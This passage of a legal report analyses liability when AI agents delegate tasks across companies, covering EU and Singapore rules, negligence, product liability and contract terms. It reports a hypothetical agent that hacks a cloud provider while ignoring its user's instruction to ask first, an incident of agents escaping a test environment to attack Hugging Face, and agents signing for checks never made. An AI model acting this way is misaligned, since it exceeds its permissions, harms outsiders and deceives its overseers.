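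Once the duties apply, the companies will have to decide who the deployer is. The credit company runs the system, so it may be both provider and deployer. The building firm only sends a question and receives an answer. It can't see inside the system or stop it, so it is hard to say that the firm uses it "under its authority". If the credit company is the only deployer, its staff have to oversee the rating, but nobody has a duty under Article 26 to oversee the firm's decision to drop the joiner. If the firm is also a deployer, it has that duty, but it must then monitor a service whose workings it can't see. Under Article 27, it would also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before the first use and notify the authorities of the result, which its agent can't do if it found the credit checker only a second ago.

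A firm can also accidentally become a provider. Suppose the credit company rates only limited companies, and the building firm's purchasing agent asks it about the joiner anyway. Under Article 25, anyone who changes an existing AI system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. On a strict reading, the building firm would take on a provider's duties for a system it has never seen. A court might decide that one question doesn't change a system's purpose, but a firm that sent such questions every week would have a weaker defence.

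The original provider would then have to help the new one. Under the amended article, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence such as "limited companies only, not individuals" on the Agent Card might be enough to protect the credit company. The building firm could enforce the same limit with a simple check on the type of supplier before each request.

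Article 25 also requires the credit company to have a written agreement with each supplier of an AI model, tool or service that it uses in its high-risk system. The agreement has to specify the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. This is ordinary contract work for a language model that the company chose last year. But if the company's agent calls an unfamiliar outside agent halfway through a rating, the wording seems to cover that service too, and the company would need the agreement before the call.

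### Singapore's advice on agents from outside

Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance instead. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (version 1.5, May 2026) leaves the deploying organisation accountable and focuses on how it can meet that responsibility when someone else runs the agent. It treats an outside operator as a risk factor in itself, and notes that agents are harder to test once they cross organisational boundaries.

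IMDA advises the deployer to settle security, performance and data protection in the contract, and to ask the outside party what its agent can do and how it handles data. The deployer should also look for technical features such as a separate identity for each agent and a log of the tools it used. If the answers are unsatisfactory, IMDA advises the deployer to reconsider whether the risk is acceptable, find an alternative or reduce what the agent does.

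MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, goes further. By default, it confines each agent built into a supplier's software to that supplier's own system. According to IMDA, MSD reasons that each supplier has tested its agent there but perhaps not in combination with other companies' systems. The restriction protects MSD without requiring any supplier's cooperation, but it rules out most of what A2A is for.

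Singapore's data protection regulator is moving in a similar direction to the EU. Its June 2026 proposals, summarised in Latham & Watkins' *Singapore AI Guidance* (2026), give deployers primary responsibility for personal data in generative AI systems. A company that builds a custom system for a deployer may be a "data intermediary", roughly a processor. A model provider that uses its customers' prompts to develop its own models takes on the full duties of an organisation for that use, much as a European processor would become a controller. These rules define roles for companies that already deal with each other, and IMDA's advice on contracts likewise assumes there is time to negotiate one.

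### A small customer and a dominant supplier

Retained responsibility makes sense if the customer can question its supplier, refuse bad terms and leave. A builder with twelve employees, paying a few euros per rating to a credit company with half the market, can do little of this. Holding the builder responsible will not improve the ratings, because the credit company has no reason to change its service for such a small customer.

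Holding the builder responsible still does some good where it has control. The builder can limit how much money depends on a rating, so it should answer for that choice, but it would be unreasonable to blame it for failing to inspect the credit company's data. Article 28 of DORA makes some allowance for size by requiring financial firms to manage supplier risk in proportion to their scale and the importance of the service. A small insurer can therefore do less checking than a large bank, although it remains just as responsible for the outcome.

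Compulsory contract terms give small customers some help. One technology supplier doubted whether DORA's terms applied, because it was already subject to the EU's general cybersecurity directive. EIOPA's statement said that this made no difference, and that other contractual arrangements must not limit audit and access rights. A small insurer can now show that answer to a reluctant supplier. But the duty to obtain the terms falls on the insurer, so a supplier that refuses to sign loses only one customer. The model terms that the AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to publish will save legal fees, but they are voluntary, so a dominant supplier can refuse them.

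Duties that apply directly to the supplier work better because they do not depend on the customer's bargaining power. A GDPR regulator can investigate a processor whether its customer is a builder or a bank, and the AI Act will require providers to correct faults for all their deployers. One investigation can also protect thousands of customers who could not have paid for their own.

DORA applies this idea to the largest technology suppliers in finance. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities can designate a supplier as critical, using criteria set out in a separate 2024 regulation (Elvinger Hoss Prussen, *DORA (Digital Operational Resilience Act)*, 2026). They consider how many financial firms rely on the supplier, how badly its failure would affect the financial system and how easily customers could replace it. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including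 Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. One of the authorities becomes each designated supplier's lead overseer and can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes.

The overseer can fine a supplier up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it withholds information or obstructs an inspection, for up to six months. But the supplier can reject a recommendation if it explains why within 60 days. National supervisors can then, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. The strongest sanction therefore reaches the supplier through its customers, who would have to find a replacement at short notice.

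A specialist credit checker would probably never be critical enough to qualify, and the building firm is not a financial firm. This oversight would therefore reach their transaction only indirectly, for example if the credit company ran its agent on one of the designated cloud services. The overseer would mostly look at that service's security, availability and continuity. It would have no reason to ask whether the credit company, one of the service's many customers, was rating suppliers on accounts that were 26 months old.

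## Who compensates an outsider who is harmed?

A fine on the credit company or its cloud service would go to public funds, not to the shopkeeper who opened late because the materials never came. She has no contract with the building firm or the credit company, so to recover her 20,000 euros from either, she needs a civil liability rule that makes companies compensate outsiders.

The shopkeeper has lost only money, but a delegated task can also injure someone. Suppose the building firm's agent asks an engineering company's agent how much weight a temporary walkway can carry. The answer is far too high, and the walkway collapses under a courier, who breaks his leg. The courier is also an outsider, but the law gives him a much better chance of compensation than the shopkeeper.

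### Carelessness towards strangers

*Negligence* means failing to take the care the law requires towards someone else. According to IMDA, claimants in common-law countries must generally prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused a loss that was not too remote.

The courier could bring such a claim against both companies. The building firm put up a walkway for people to use, and it may have been careless to rely on a single unchecked figure. The engineering company sells load calculations to builders, so it could expect strangers to use structures built from them. It may have been careless if it never tested its agent on walkways. Neither company can usually escape liability by proving that the other was careless too.

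The shopkeeper faces an older obstacle, unrelated to AI. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), workmen cut the power cable to a factory. The English Court of Appeal compensated the factory for the metal spoiled in its furnace, but not for the profit it lost on later batches it couldn't make while the power was off. Judges worry that one mistake could otherwise bring claims from everybody whose business it disrupted. Here, those claimants might include the shopkeeper's staff and the café next door.

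Her negligence claim would therefore probably fail under English law. French law has no such general bar. Singapore's courts apply the same test of duty to financial and physical harm, though she would still need a close enough relationship there with the company she sued. Her lease may be more useful. If it promised an opening date, she can claim from her landlord, who can claim from the building firm under the building contract.

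### Singapore's test case

IMDA's working group tested negligence law on a case where the agent did something nobody had asked for. The group met between March and May 2026 and had more than 20 members from universities, law firms, public bodies and companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta.

In the group's hypothetical, Company Y sells a personal assistant agent that can operate a web browser. Alice uses it for everyday chores. She lets it open a document, stored with cloud provider Z, that contains her phone number and card details. Each time she sets a task, she tells the agent to ask her before taking any sensitive or high-impact action.

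Alice tells the agent to enrol her in a popular class that opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, so the agent can't open the document, and it hacks into Z's servers to get the data. The break-in prolongs the outage, costs Z money and exposes other customers' documents. Some of those customers then lose money to identity thieves. The agent classes the break-in as high-impact in its written reasoning, but doesn't ask Alice because she is asleep and the class might soon fill up.

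To decide who had been careless, the group began with what each actor could control:

| Actor | What it controls | Reasonable measures in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests and built-in limits | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts; disclose remaining weaknesses |
| Tool provider | How the browser tool works and who may use it | The tool worked correctly, but perhaps it should have blocked known harmful sites |
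| Company Y | How the agent combines model, tools and instructions | Test for unsafe actions, add safeguards, let Alice supervise the agent, disclose remaining risks |
| Alice | Her instructions, approvals and monitoring | Tell the agent to ask first, as she did; watch it work, if that is realistic |
| Cloud provider Z | Little beyond its own systems | Ordinary security, and perhaps defences designed to keep agents out |
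| Z's other customers | Where they keep their documents | None |

The group suggested judging Alice by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do. A company such as the building firm would presumably face a stricter standard. In IMDA's longer list of actors, a business that deploys an agent controls its permissions, guardrails and human oversight. The business can go wrong by using the agent for an unsuitable job or by failing to test and monitor it, but it doesn't control design faults or outages in other companies' tools. The building firm in the walkway case is in much the same position.

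Most members thought existing law, mainly contract and negligence, could deal with many cases involving agents, though victims would find claims expensive and hard to prove. The group generally agreed that each actor could foresee that its carelessness might harm Z and Z's customers. But a duty of care also requires *proximity*, a sufficiently close and direct relationship. Company Y may have been best placed to stop the agent, but if it owed a duty to Z, it might owe one to everyone on the internet. One answer is that companies which sell software at scale already have to keep it secure. The courier avoids most of this difficulty because the building firm knew people would use its walkway.

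The members disagreed about how much to expect of model developers. Some would expect them to address only general risks, such as invented facts and leaked data, because developers cannot anticipate every use. Others replied that developers have the most control over the model and should do more. The narrower view is more convincing for the walkway, because the engineering company chose to use a general-purpose model for load calculations and so should have tested the model on them.

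### Does it matter that nobody expected it?

Negligence covers only harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, and the group disagreed most clearly about this requirement. The type of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact way it happened need not be. IMDA gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it could have foreseen that a trading agent might cause financial losses. On this view, a company does not escape liability just because its agent caused the harm in an unexpected way.

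Other members thought that general-purpose agents could cause types of harm that nobody could have foreseen. Hacking a cloud provider is arguably very different from booking a class. Others argued that everyone now knows that agents behave unexpectedly, so anyone who builds or uses one accepts that risk. Taken literally, that would make every type of harm foreseeable, and the test would no longer exclude any. IMDA accepts that foreseeability would probably remain a problem unless someone defined the type of harm more narrowly.

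Events have since made hacking much easier to foresee. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 July 2026, two months after IMDA's paper, OpenAI reported its agents' part in the attack. The evaluation group METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had carried it out. A model developer could hardly argue now that nobody expected such an attack, although a consumer like Alice still might.

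Foreseeability matters less for most delegated tasks, because a wrong rating or load figure is the most obvious thing that can go wrong when one company asks another for an answer. Foreseeability would become an issue if, for example, the credit checker broke into the supplier's bank to get fresher data.

Some claims, such as fraud, depend on what the defendant knew, which is harder to establish for software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault led two trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority of the Singapore court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program that profited, and let the trades stand. A dissenting judge preferred to ask whether any reasonable trader would have recognised the price as a mistake. IMDA doubts that the majority's approach suits language-model agents, which can make choices no programmer considered.

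### When one company acts for another

The law of *agency* covers people and companies that act on someone else's behalf. Software can't be an agent in this sense. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. So if the purchasing agent does damage, the building firm can't blame it as if it were a disobedient employee.

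Air Canada tried a similar defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The chatbot on its website had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own words. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate Moffatt for negligent misrepresentation.

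The decision shows that a company answers for what its chatbot tells the public. By the same reasoning, the building firm could not defend itself against the courier's claim by saying that software had approved the walkway. But Moffatt was a customer, the chatbot was on the airline's own website, and a small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts. The tribunal also didn't need to decide who is responsible when the wrong answer comes from another organisation's agent.

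Who compensates the courier depends partly on whether the engineering company acts as the building firm's agent. Under the Restatement's test, which Chang (2026) goes through in *Algorithm as Agent*, both sides must agree to the arrangement, and the agent must act on the principal's behalf and under its control. The principal is generally liable automatically for the agent's wrongs only if the agent is also an employee, whose way of working the principal has the right to control. An engineering company that serves hundreds of builders by its own methods looks much more like an independent contractor. The courier would therefore usually claim against the building firm for carelessly relying on the figure and against the engineering company for carelessly producing it.

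### Suing the supplier directly

Some statutes extend liability further. American employment discrimination law covers an employer and "any agent" of the employer, and *Mobley v. Workday* is testing how that applies to software suppliers. Workday sells recruitment software that can score and recommend job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used it. According to Chang, they all rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

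In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. She read the complaint as alleging that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria mechanically. She also saw nothing in the discrimination statutes that treated delegating a task to software differently from delegating it to a person.

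Workday's customers cannot inspect its scoring rules, which makes it harder to argue that they control Workday. Chang replies that the right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer can switch off a feature, change its settings, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. But Chang would not extend the theory to a company that supplies a database without scoring.

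Suppose the building firm's agent asks an outside agent to shortlist carpenters. Under the theory in *Mobley*, a rejected carpenter could sue the screening company directly, even without a contract with it. The argument would be weaker if the building firm had found the service only a minute before using it, because the firm could still ignore the shortlist but would have no settings to change and perhaps no right to an audit. An outside agent that only confirmed whether each carpenter held a licence would probably count as a mere tool.

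No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 22 June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of the claims Workday was then challenging, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

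On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the collective action over age discrimination and to refuse a class action that could cover millions of people. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that she had not yet ruled. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027 and quotes Workday calling itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that each employer configures the software and makes its own choices, so a court could decide whether Workday acted as an employer's agent only job by job. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

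If Workday wins these motions, applicants could still bring individual claims, but many would find that too expensive. Workday's defence also shows how an outsider can struggle to hold either company responsible. Workday says the employer made the decision, and an employer could say it relied on Workday's score.

*Mobley* would not help the courier or the shopkeeper, because the word "agent" matters there only through the discrimination statutes.

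### Defective products

Under *product liability*, a manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The claimant proves the defect, the damage and the link between them. Singapore's product rules are narrow and don't cover losses from AI, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive does include software:

| | What the directive covers | What it leaves out |
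|---|---|---|
| Products | Software, including online software and AI systems | Information, services in general, and free software developed non-commercially |
| Claimants | Individuals | Companies |
| Harm | Death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data | Purely financial loss, property used only for work, and data used for work |
| Defendants | Manufacturers, including AI providers; importers; companies that sell under their own brand; in some cases, others in the supply chain | Companies that only use the product |
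| Start date | Products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 | Earlier products, which remain under the 1985 directive |

The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) notes that software counts as a product regardless of how a company supplies it. The engineering company's agent can therefore be a product even though it never leaves the company's servers. The building firm is only a user, but it could become a defendant if it sold the agent under its own name or substantially modified it and put it back on the market.

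The directive does not cover the shopkeeper's lost trade. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about money lost by an AI agent. The building firm can't use the directive to recover its 100,000 euros either, because it is a company and its loss is financial.

The courier is an individual with a physical injury, so his claim fits the directive much better. But the engineering company could argue that a wrong number, not defective software, caused his injury. The Court of Justice of the EU accepted a similar distinction in 2021, under the 1985 directive. It held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The courier could reasonably reply that the program was built to calculate loads and calculated one wrongly. Courts will have to decide whether the wrong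 number is more like bad advice in a newspaper or a defect in the program.

The directive also makes the courier's claim easier to prove. If the courier presents a plausible case, a court can order the engineering company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The company can't defend itself by showing that a later update under its control introduced the fault. Manufacturers responsible for the same injury are jointly and severally liable, so the courier can claim the whole sum from any of them.

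The start date will cause arguments. An agent launched in 2025 falls under the old directive, but a court may have to decide whether a major update has made it a new product. According to the Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), both regimes will probably operate for about ten years, and national preparations are uneven, with Germany well ahead of Spain. Ireland had published no draft law five days before the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

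Outsiders whom the directive does not cover rely on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but has withdrawn it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving such rules. Italy has acted alone, and Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives people harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against liability insurers. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI should count as products, and its consultation runs until 14 January 2027.

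### Should someone pay without a fault or a defect?

The courier may be unable to prove either carelessness or a defect. Under the widest form of *strict liability*, he would need to prove only that the defendant's activity injured him. Courts have mostly reserved such rules for dangerous activities. Some members of IMDA's group compared an agent's unexpected behaviour to the dangerous escape in *Rylands v Fletcher*, but others objected to treating agents in general as dangerous.

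Supporters of strict liability wanted victims to be compensated without first having to work out whether the model, the system or the instructions had failed. They also expected clear liability to encourage suppliers to define their products more narrowly and build better safeguards. Opponents feared unlimited claims, because an agent can do harm in far more ways than a lawnmower can. They thought companies might stay out of some markets, and users with nothing to lose might become careless. They also objected that strict liability would treat a company that had tested its agent thoroughly the same as one that had not. Supporters replied that even a careful company had chosen to release something it knew to be unpredictable.

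Both sides have a point, but they are partly thinking of different harms. The fear of unlimited claims is stronger for financial losses, which can spread from one business to the next, than for physical injuries such as a broken leg. The group discussed several compromises, such as capping the amount owed, limiting liability to certain high-risk uses, or limiting it to harm one or two steps away from the defendant. It also discussed keeping fault as the test but making the company disprove it.

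The group also considered making *one party pay first*. The law would define a set of companies that share strict liability, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer. One of them, chosen for its ability to pay or its closeness to the victim, would compensate the victim at once and then recover money from the others according to their responsibility. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 already does something similar for self-driving cars. The insurer pays the victim and can then claim from whoever was at fault, which may be the manufacturer.

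In the walkway case, the building firm is the natural choice to pay first. The courier knows whose walkway it was, may never have heard of the engineering company, and should not have to wait while two sets of experts argue about an AI model. Building firms also usually have insurance against injuries to the public. The choice is less obvious if the delegating party is a consumer like Alice, and Company Y would then be a better candidate because it can insure against such claims and spread the cost over all its users.

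This arrangement protects outsiders only if the first payer is solvent or insured, and it is fair to that payer only if it can, in practice, recover money from the others responsible. If the building firm cannot prove what went wrong inside the engineering company's agent, it will bear the whole loss, and the engineering company will lose the financial incentive to take care described in the earlier model. IMDA notes that deciding which companies belong in the group and which one pays first would be complex.

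### Two American measures

If the walkway had collapsed in California, AB 316 would have prevented both companies from arguing in their defence that the AI had caused the courier's harm autonomously. But the statute gives him no new claim, so he would still have to prove negligence or find another legal basis. Each company could argue that it didn't cause the collapse, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the other company was more to blame.

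The AI Agent Accountability Act, a US Senate bill sponsored by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, is narrower. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to build in reasonable safeguards when it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack.

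The bill would close a gap in present law, which Dickinson Wright points out generally requires intentional or knowing conduct. That is difficult to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. In IMDA's hypothetical, cloud provider Z could use the bill's test for developers. Alice would probably not be liable, since she had told the agent to ask first. The courier and the shopkeeper could not use the bill, because nobody hacked anything.

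*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported the bill's introduction on 1 October. It was still a proposal when Dickinson Wright described it on 9 November, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes their plans for AI legislation as still unclear. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, is a separate bill with a similar name.

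### Do the rules assume only one agent?

Srinivasan argues that lawmakers have assumed a simple chain of command, in which one company builds an AI system, another deploys it and a person directs it. AB 316, the EU's AI Act and the Senate bill, with its operators and developers, all follow this pattern. Even IMDA's hypothetical has only one agent. The walkway case has two, each with its own model developer, tools and system provider, and a third agent could join without the building firm knowing.

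Harm can also come from the exchange between two agents that each work as intended. Suppose the building firm's agent gives the walkway's span as "4", meaning metres, and the engineering company's agent reads it as feet. The second agent then returns a figure that is right for a much shorter walkway, and it is hard to say which product was defective.

Defenders of existing law reply that courts have long dealt with cases involving several wrongdoers. Some members of IMDA's group pointed out that judges already divide losses according to each party's carelessness. They can do so even when the facts remain uncertain. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove which hunter had fired it, so the Supreme Court of California required each to show that the pellet was not his, and held both liable because neither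 could.

This reply is strong in the courier's case. A court could ask whether the building firm should have sent a figure without a unit and whether the engineering company should have accepted it, without needing a theory of how AI agents interact. If both were careless, they would be jointly and severally liable to him.

The reply is weaker if the courier doesn't know whom to sue. The approach in *Summers* worked because both hunters had been careless and both were in court. If the engineering company's agent had passed the calculation to a third company, the courier might never learn of it. Srinivasan adds that without a record of what passed between the agents, a court has no basis for dividing the fault. IMDA's group also split on this, with some members seeing an ordinary problem of evidence and others thinking that agents made proof harder than anything courts had faced before.

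The missing record does the most damage to the company that has paid the courier and wants some of the money back. It would hurt the courier directly only if each company owed just its own share, which is one of the solutions Srinivasan mentions. He would then lose the share of any company he could not identify.

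## How do contracts share the risk, and what if the remote agent subcontracts?

A company that has paid an outsider can recover the money more easily if its contract with the other company settles who owes what. The building firm may have such a contract without knowing it. Dickinson Wright points out that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can make a binding contract without anyone reviewing it. If the purchasing agent accepted the credit company's standard terms to get its rating, the firm would probably be bound by them under a similar rule.

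### What the usual terms do

A *warranty* is a promise that something is true. The credit company might warrant that it never bases a rating on accounts more than 12 months old. If it uses older ones, the building firm only has to prove that the company broke its promise and that this caused the loss, not that the company was careless. The warranty makes part of the company's responsibility for service behaviour legally enforceable, but the firm is still accountable for relying on the rating.

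An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's loss, often from an outsider's claim. In the walkway case, the engineering company could promise to repay whatever the building firm owes the courier because of a wrong load figure. Exceptions can greatly limit this protection. In December 2023 Anthropic promised to defend paying business customers against claims that their authorised use of its models infringed copyright and similar rights. According to Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, the promise excluded combinations of the models with technology or content from elsewhere. A credit checker combines a language model with data from a company register, so it might fall within that exception.

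A *liability cap* limits what one party can owe the other, which can also weaken that party's reason to be careful. In the earlier model, the credit company saved 1,000 euros per task by not taking care, which left a 2% chance of an undetected error even when the customer was careful. If the company is liable for losses when it doesn't take care, a cap of 50,000 euros reduces its expected payment to 1,000 euros (2% of 50,000), the same as the cost of care. Under any lower cap, not taking care is cheaper, even if the building firm can always prove the breach.

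A *disclaimer* excludes liability altogether, for example by offering a service "as is". It removes the compensation, but the credit company's data would still be out of date, other customers would still receive wrong ratings, and a regulator could still act. Courts don't enforce every disclaimer. Under the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and it can exclude liability for other losses it negligently causes only if the term is reasonable.

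### What a contract cannot do

A contract generally binds only the parties that agreed to it. The shopkeeper never accepted the credit company's cap, so it does not reduce whatever claim the law gives her. The two companies can agree that one of them will ultimately bear her 20,000 euro loss, but this doesn't protect her or the other company if the one that promised to pay goes bankrupt.

Even if the contract requires the credit company to pay the building firm back, the firm's owners will ask why the managers paid 100,000 euros in advance after one check. They may also ask why the managers accepted a liability cap of 10,000 euros on a service that they used for a decision ten times as large.

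If a confidentiality clause covers everything the credit company sends, the firm may be unable to show its auditor the basis of the rating. The contract therefore needs an exception for disclosures to owners, auditors, regulators and courts.

### What AI providers' standard terms contain

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. The tools came from OpenAI, GitHub, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, JetBrains, Anysphere (which makes Cursor), Replit, Sourcegraph and Google. Two researchers read the documents independently and sorted the clauses by ownership, responsibility, data use, and whether they were written with automated use in mind.

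They found the same basic bargain throughout. Users receive the rights to what the tool produces, along with responsibility for whether it is correct and lawful. The providers differ more in how they limit their own risk:

| Provider | Selected terms |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users must check the output for accuracy. Some business customers have an indemnity, but lose it if they ignored or switched off relevant safety features |
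| Anthropic (consumer terms) | Users accept the service "as is". Liability is capped at a sum based on what they paid, or 100 dollars if that is more |
| GitHub | Users must make sure that the tool's suggestions break no law and infringe nobody's rights |
| JetBrains | Users indemnify JetBrains against claims about their inputs and outputs |
| Anysphere | Users indemnify it against claims over unauthorised use, breaches of the law or the content they submit |
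| Replit | Users indemnify it for any loss that results from their use |

In three of these cases the customer indemnifies the provider, whereas the building firm would want the engineering company to indemnify it.

Treude finds that the terms treat whatever an agent does as an extension of what its user intended, so they don't distinguish between using a tool and delegating to one. A programmer who accepts one suggested line of code has the same responsibility as one whose agent rewrites and installs a whole program overnight. Anthropic's terms do define "Actions" to include operating software and interacting with other systems, but users take the risk of those too. Treude considers this coherent when a person supervises closely, but increasingly strained when nobody does, and suggests separating responsibility for starting a task, approving the plan, carrying it out and putting the result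 into use.

The comparison covers coding tools and mixes consumer terms with business terms. It is good evidence of the standard terms a company will find with a ready-made AI product, but a credit company that sells to builders might offer quite different terms.

Business terms can also exclude responsibility for other companies in the supply chain. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers who get its models through another company's cloud platform agree that Anthropic is "not responsible for Marketplace Platforms", or for anything else that the platform's owner supplies to them. If the credit company buys its language model this way and the platform fails, the building firm will seek compensation from the credit company, which has to seek its own from the platform's owner.

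### Are such terms reasonable?

Providers have good reason to limit their liability. Suppose the credit company charges 20 euros for each of its 10,000 ratings a month, and 500 are wrong, as in the earlier example. If just ten of the affected customers each lose 100,000 euros, the company would owe a million euros, or five months' revenue. Customers decide how much money to risk on a rating, and most never tell the company the amount. Without a cap, a builder who asks about a 500-euro order would pay a price that covers other customers' much larger risks.

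That is a good argument for capping liability but a weak one for disclaiming it entirely. In the earlier model, a credit company that owes nothing has no direct financial reason to keep its data fresh. Treude notes that terms that make users responsible assume users can check what they receive, and that checking gets harder as agents do more on their own.

Dickinson Wright objects that while senators want AI developers and operators to answer for hacking by their agents, one of the biggest developers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. In its view, those customers face growing liability to outsiders and shrinking protection from their suppliers. The two trends are legally compatible, since a statute can make a developer liable to a victim while a contract lets the developer recover the money from its customer. But the statute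 would then give the developer less reason to be careful.

Terms of this kind are easiest to defend when they concern how a customer uses an answer, and hardest when they concern faults that only the provider can see or repair. The parties can settle many of the cases in between through price. A company that charges 20 euros for a rating can't spend 1,000 euros producing it, but it could sell a more expensive grade of service with fresh data, proper testing and a high liability cap. Tomašev and colleagues also expect such grades, but they warn that safety could become a luxury good and want a minimum level of reliability for every user.

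### When the credit company passes work on

So far the credit company has done all the work itself. Now suppose the supplier is foreign, and the credit company's agent asks a data company's agent to read the supplier's accounts. Call the building firm A, the credit company B and the data company C. C's agent overlooks a large loan, B's agent returns "low risk", and A loses 100,000 euros.

Tomašev and colleagues would let A hold B accountable for the whole task, including C's part. A has no contract with C and may not know that C exists. B can't avoid liability by blaming C, but it can claim against C under their own agreement. The paper describes the agents themselves as liable, but in practice the claims are between the companies behind them. The building firm's own customers already expect it to fix a bad joint even if a subcontractor made it.

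Each claim is limited by the terms of the contract it is based on. The table assumes that C's mistake caused the whole loss and that A was careful.

| Terms and circumstances | A bears (euros) | B bears (euros) | C bears (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caps, and everyone can pay | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| B's liability capped at 50,000, C's at 10,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| B's liability uncapped, C's capped at 10,000 | 0 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
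| No caps, but C is insolvent | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| B disclaims all liability | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

In the last case, C made the mistake but pays nothing, because B has no loss to claim from C. Construction companies address this with a *collateral warranty*, a promise that a subcontractor makes directly to the customer at the end of the chain. If C made such a promise to A, A could claim from C even if B had disclaimed all liability or gone bankrupt.

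The same provider may accept responsibility for one kind of helper and refuse it for another. Under Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, its contract for schools, a party that shares the other's confidential information with its employees, agents or advisers is responsible for everything they do or fail to do. B therefore answers fully for C, but only where confidential information is concerned. Under Anthropic's Commercial Terms of June 2025, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, Anthropic owes customers nothing for their losses if it suspends its service because a vendor has cut off something it needs to provide that service.

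Restrictions can also pass along the chain. Anthropic's updated usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, and Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) explains that it also covers people who use other companies' products built on Anthropic's models. If B had built its credit checker on an Anthropic model, a forbidden request from A's agent could put B in breach of the policy. B therefore needs matching restrictions in its contract with A.

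### B's signed statement about C

A usually can't watch C at work, because B may want to hide its suppliers from its customers and the companies may use different monitoring systems. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that B monitor C and send A an attestation, which is a signed report on C's work. In their example, B reports that C has completed a sub-task with a quality score of 0.87 and used five hours of computing time on specialised chips. B includes this report in its own progress update.

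When B delivers the final result, it also hands over the signed statements it has collected, including C's. A then checks B's work and, separately, whether B checked C's work properly. In a longer chain, each company makes the same checks on the one below it. Handing over C's statement can conflict with B's wish for secrecy, because the signature may reveal who C is.

The signature makes it hard for B to deny that it vouched for C, but it does not show that 0.87 is a fair score or that anyone read the foreign accounts. B also has a reason to score C highly, because A may not pay otherwise. Tomašev and colleagues want an independent body to certify B's checking, which would help if the body tested how often B catches C's mistakes. B's agent might still sign for a check it never made, since claiming work that was not done is one of the failures Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded. A's contract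 should therefore make a false attestation a separate breach, with no need to prove intent.

### Accept everything or stop

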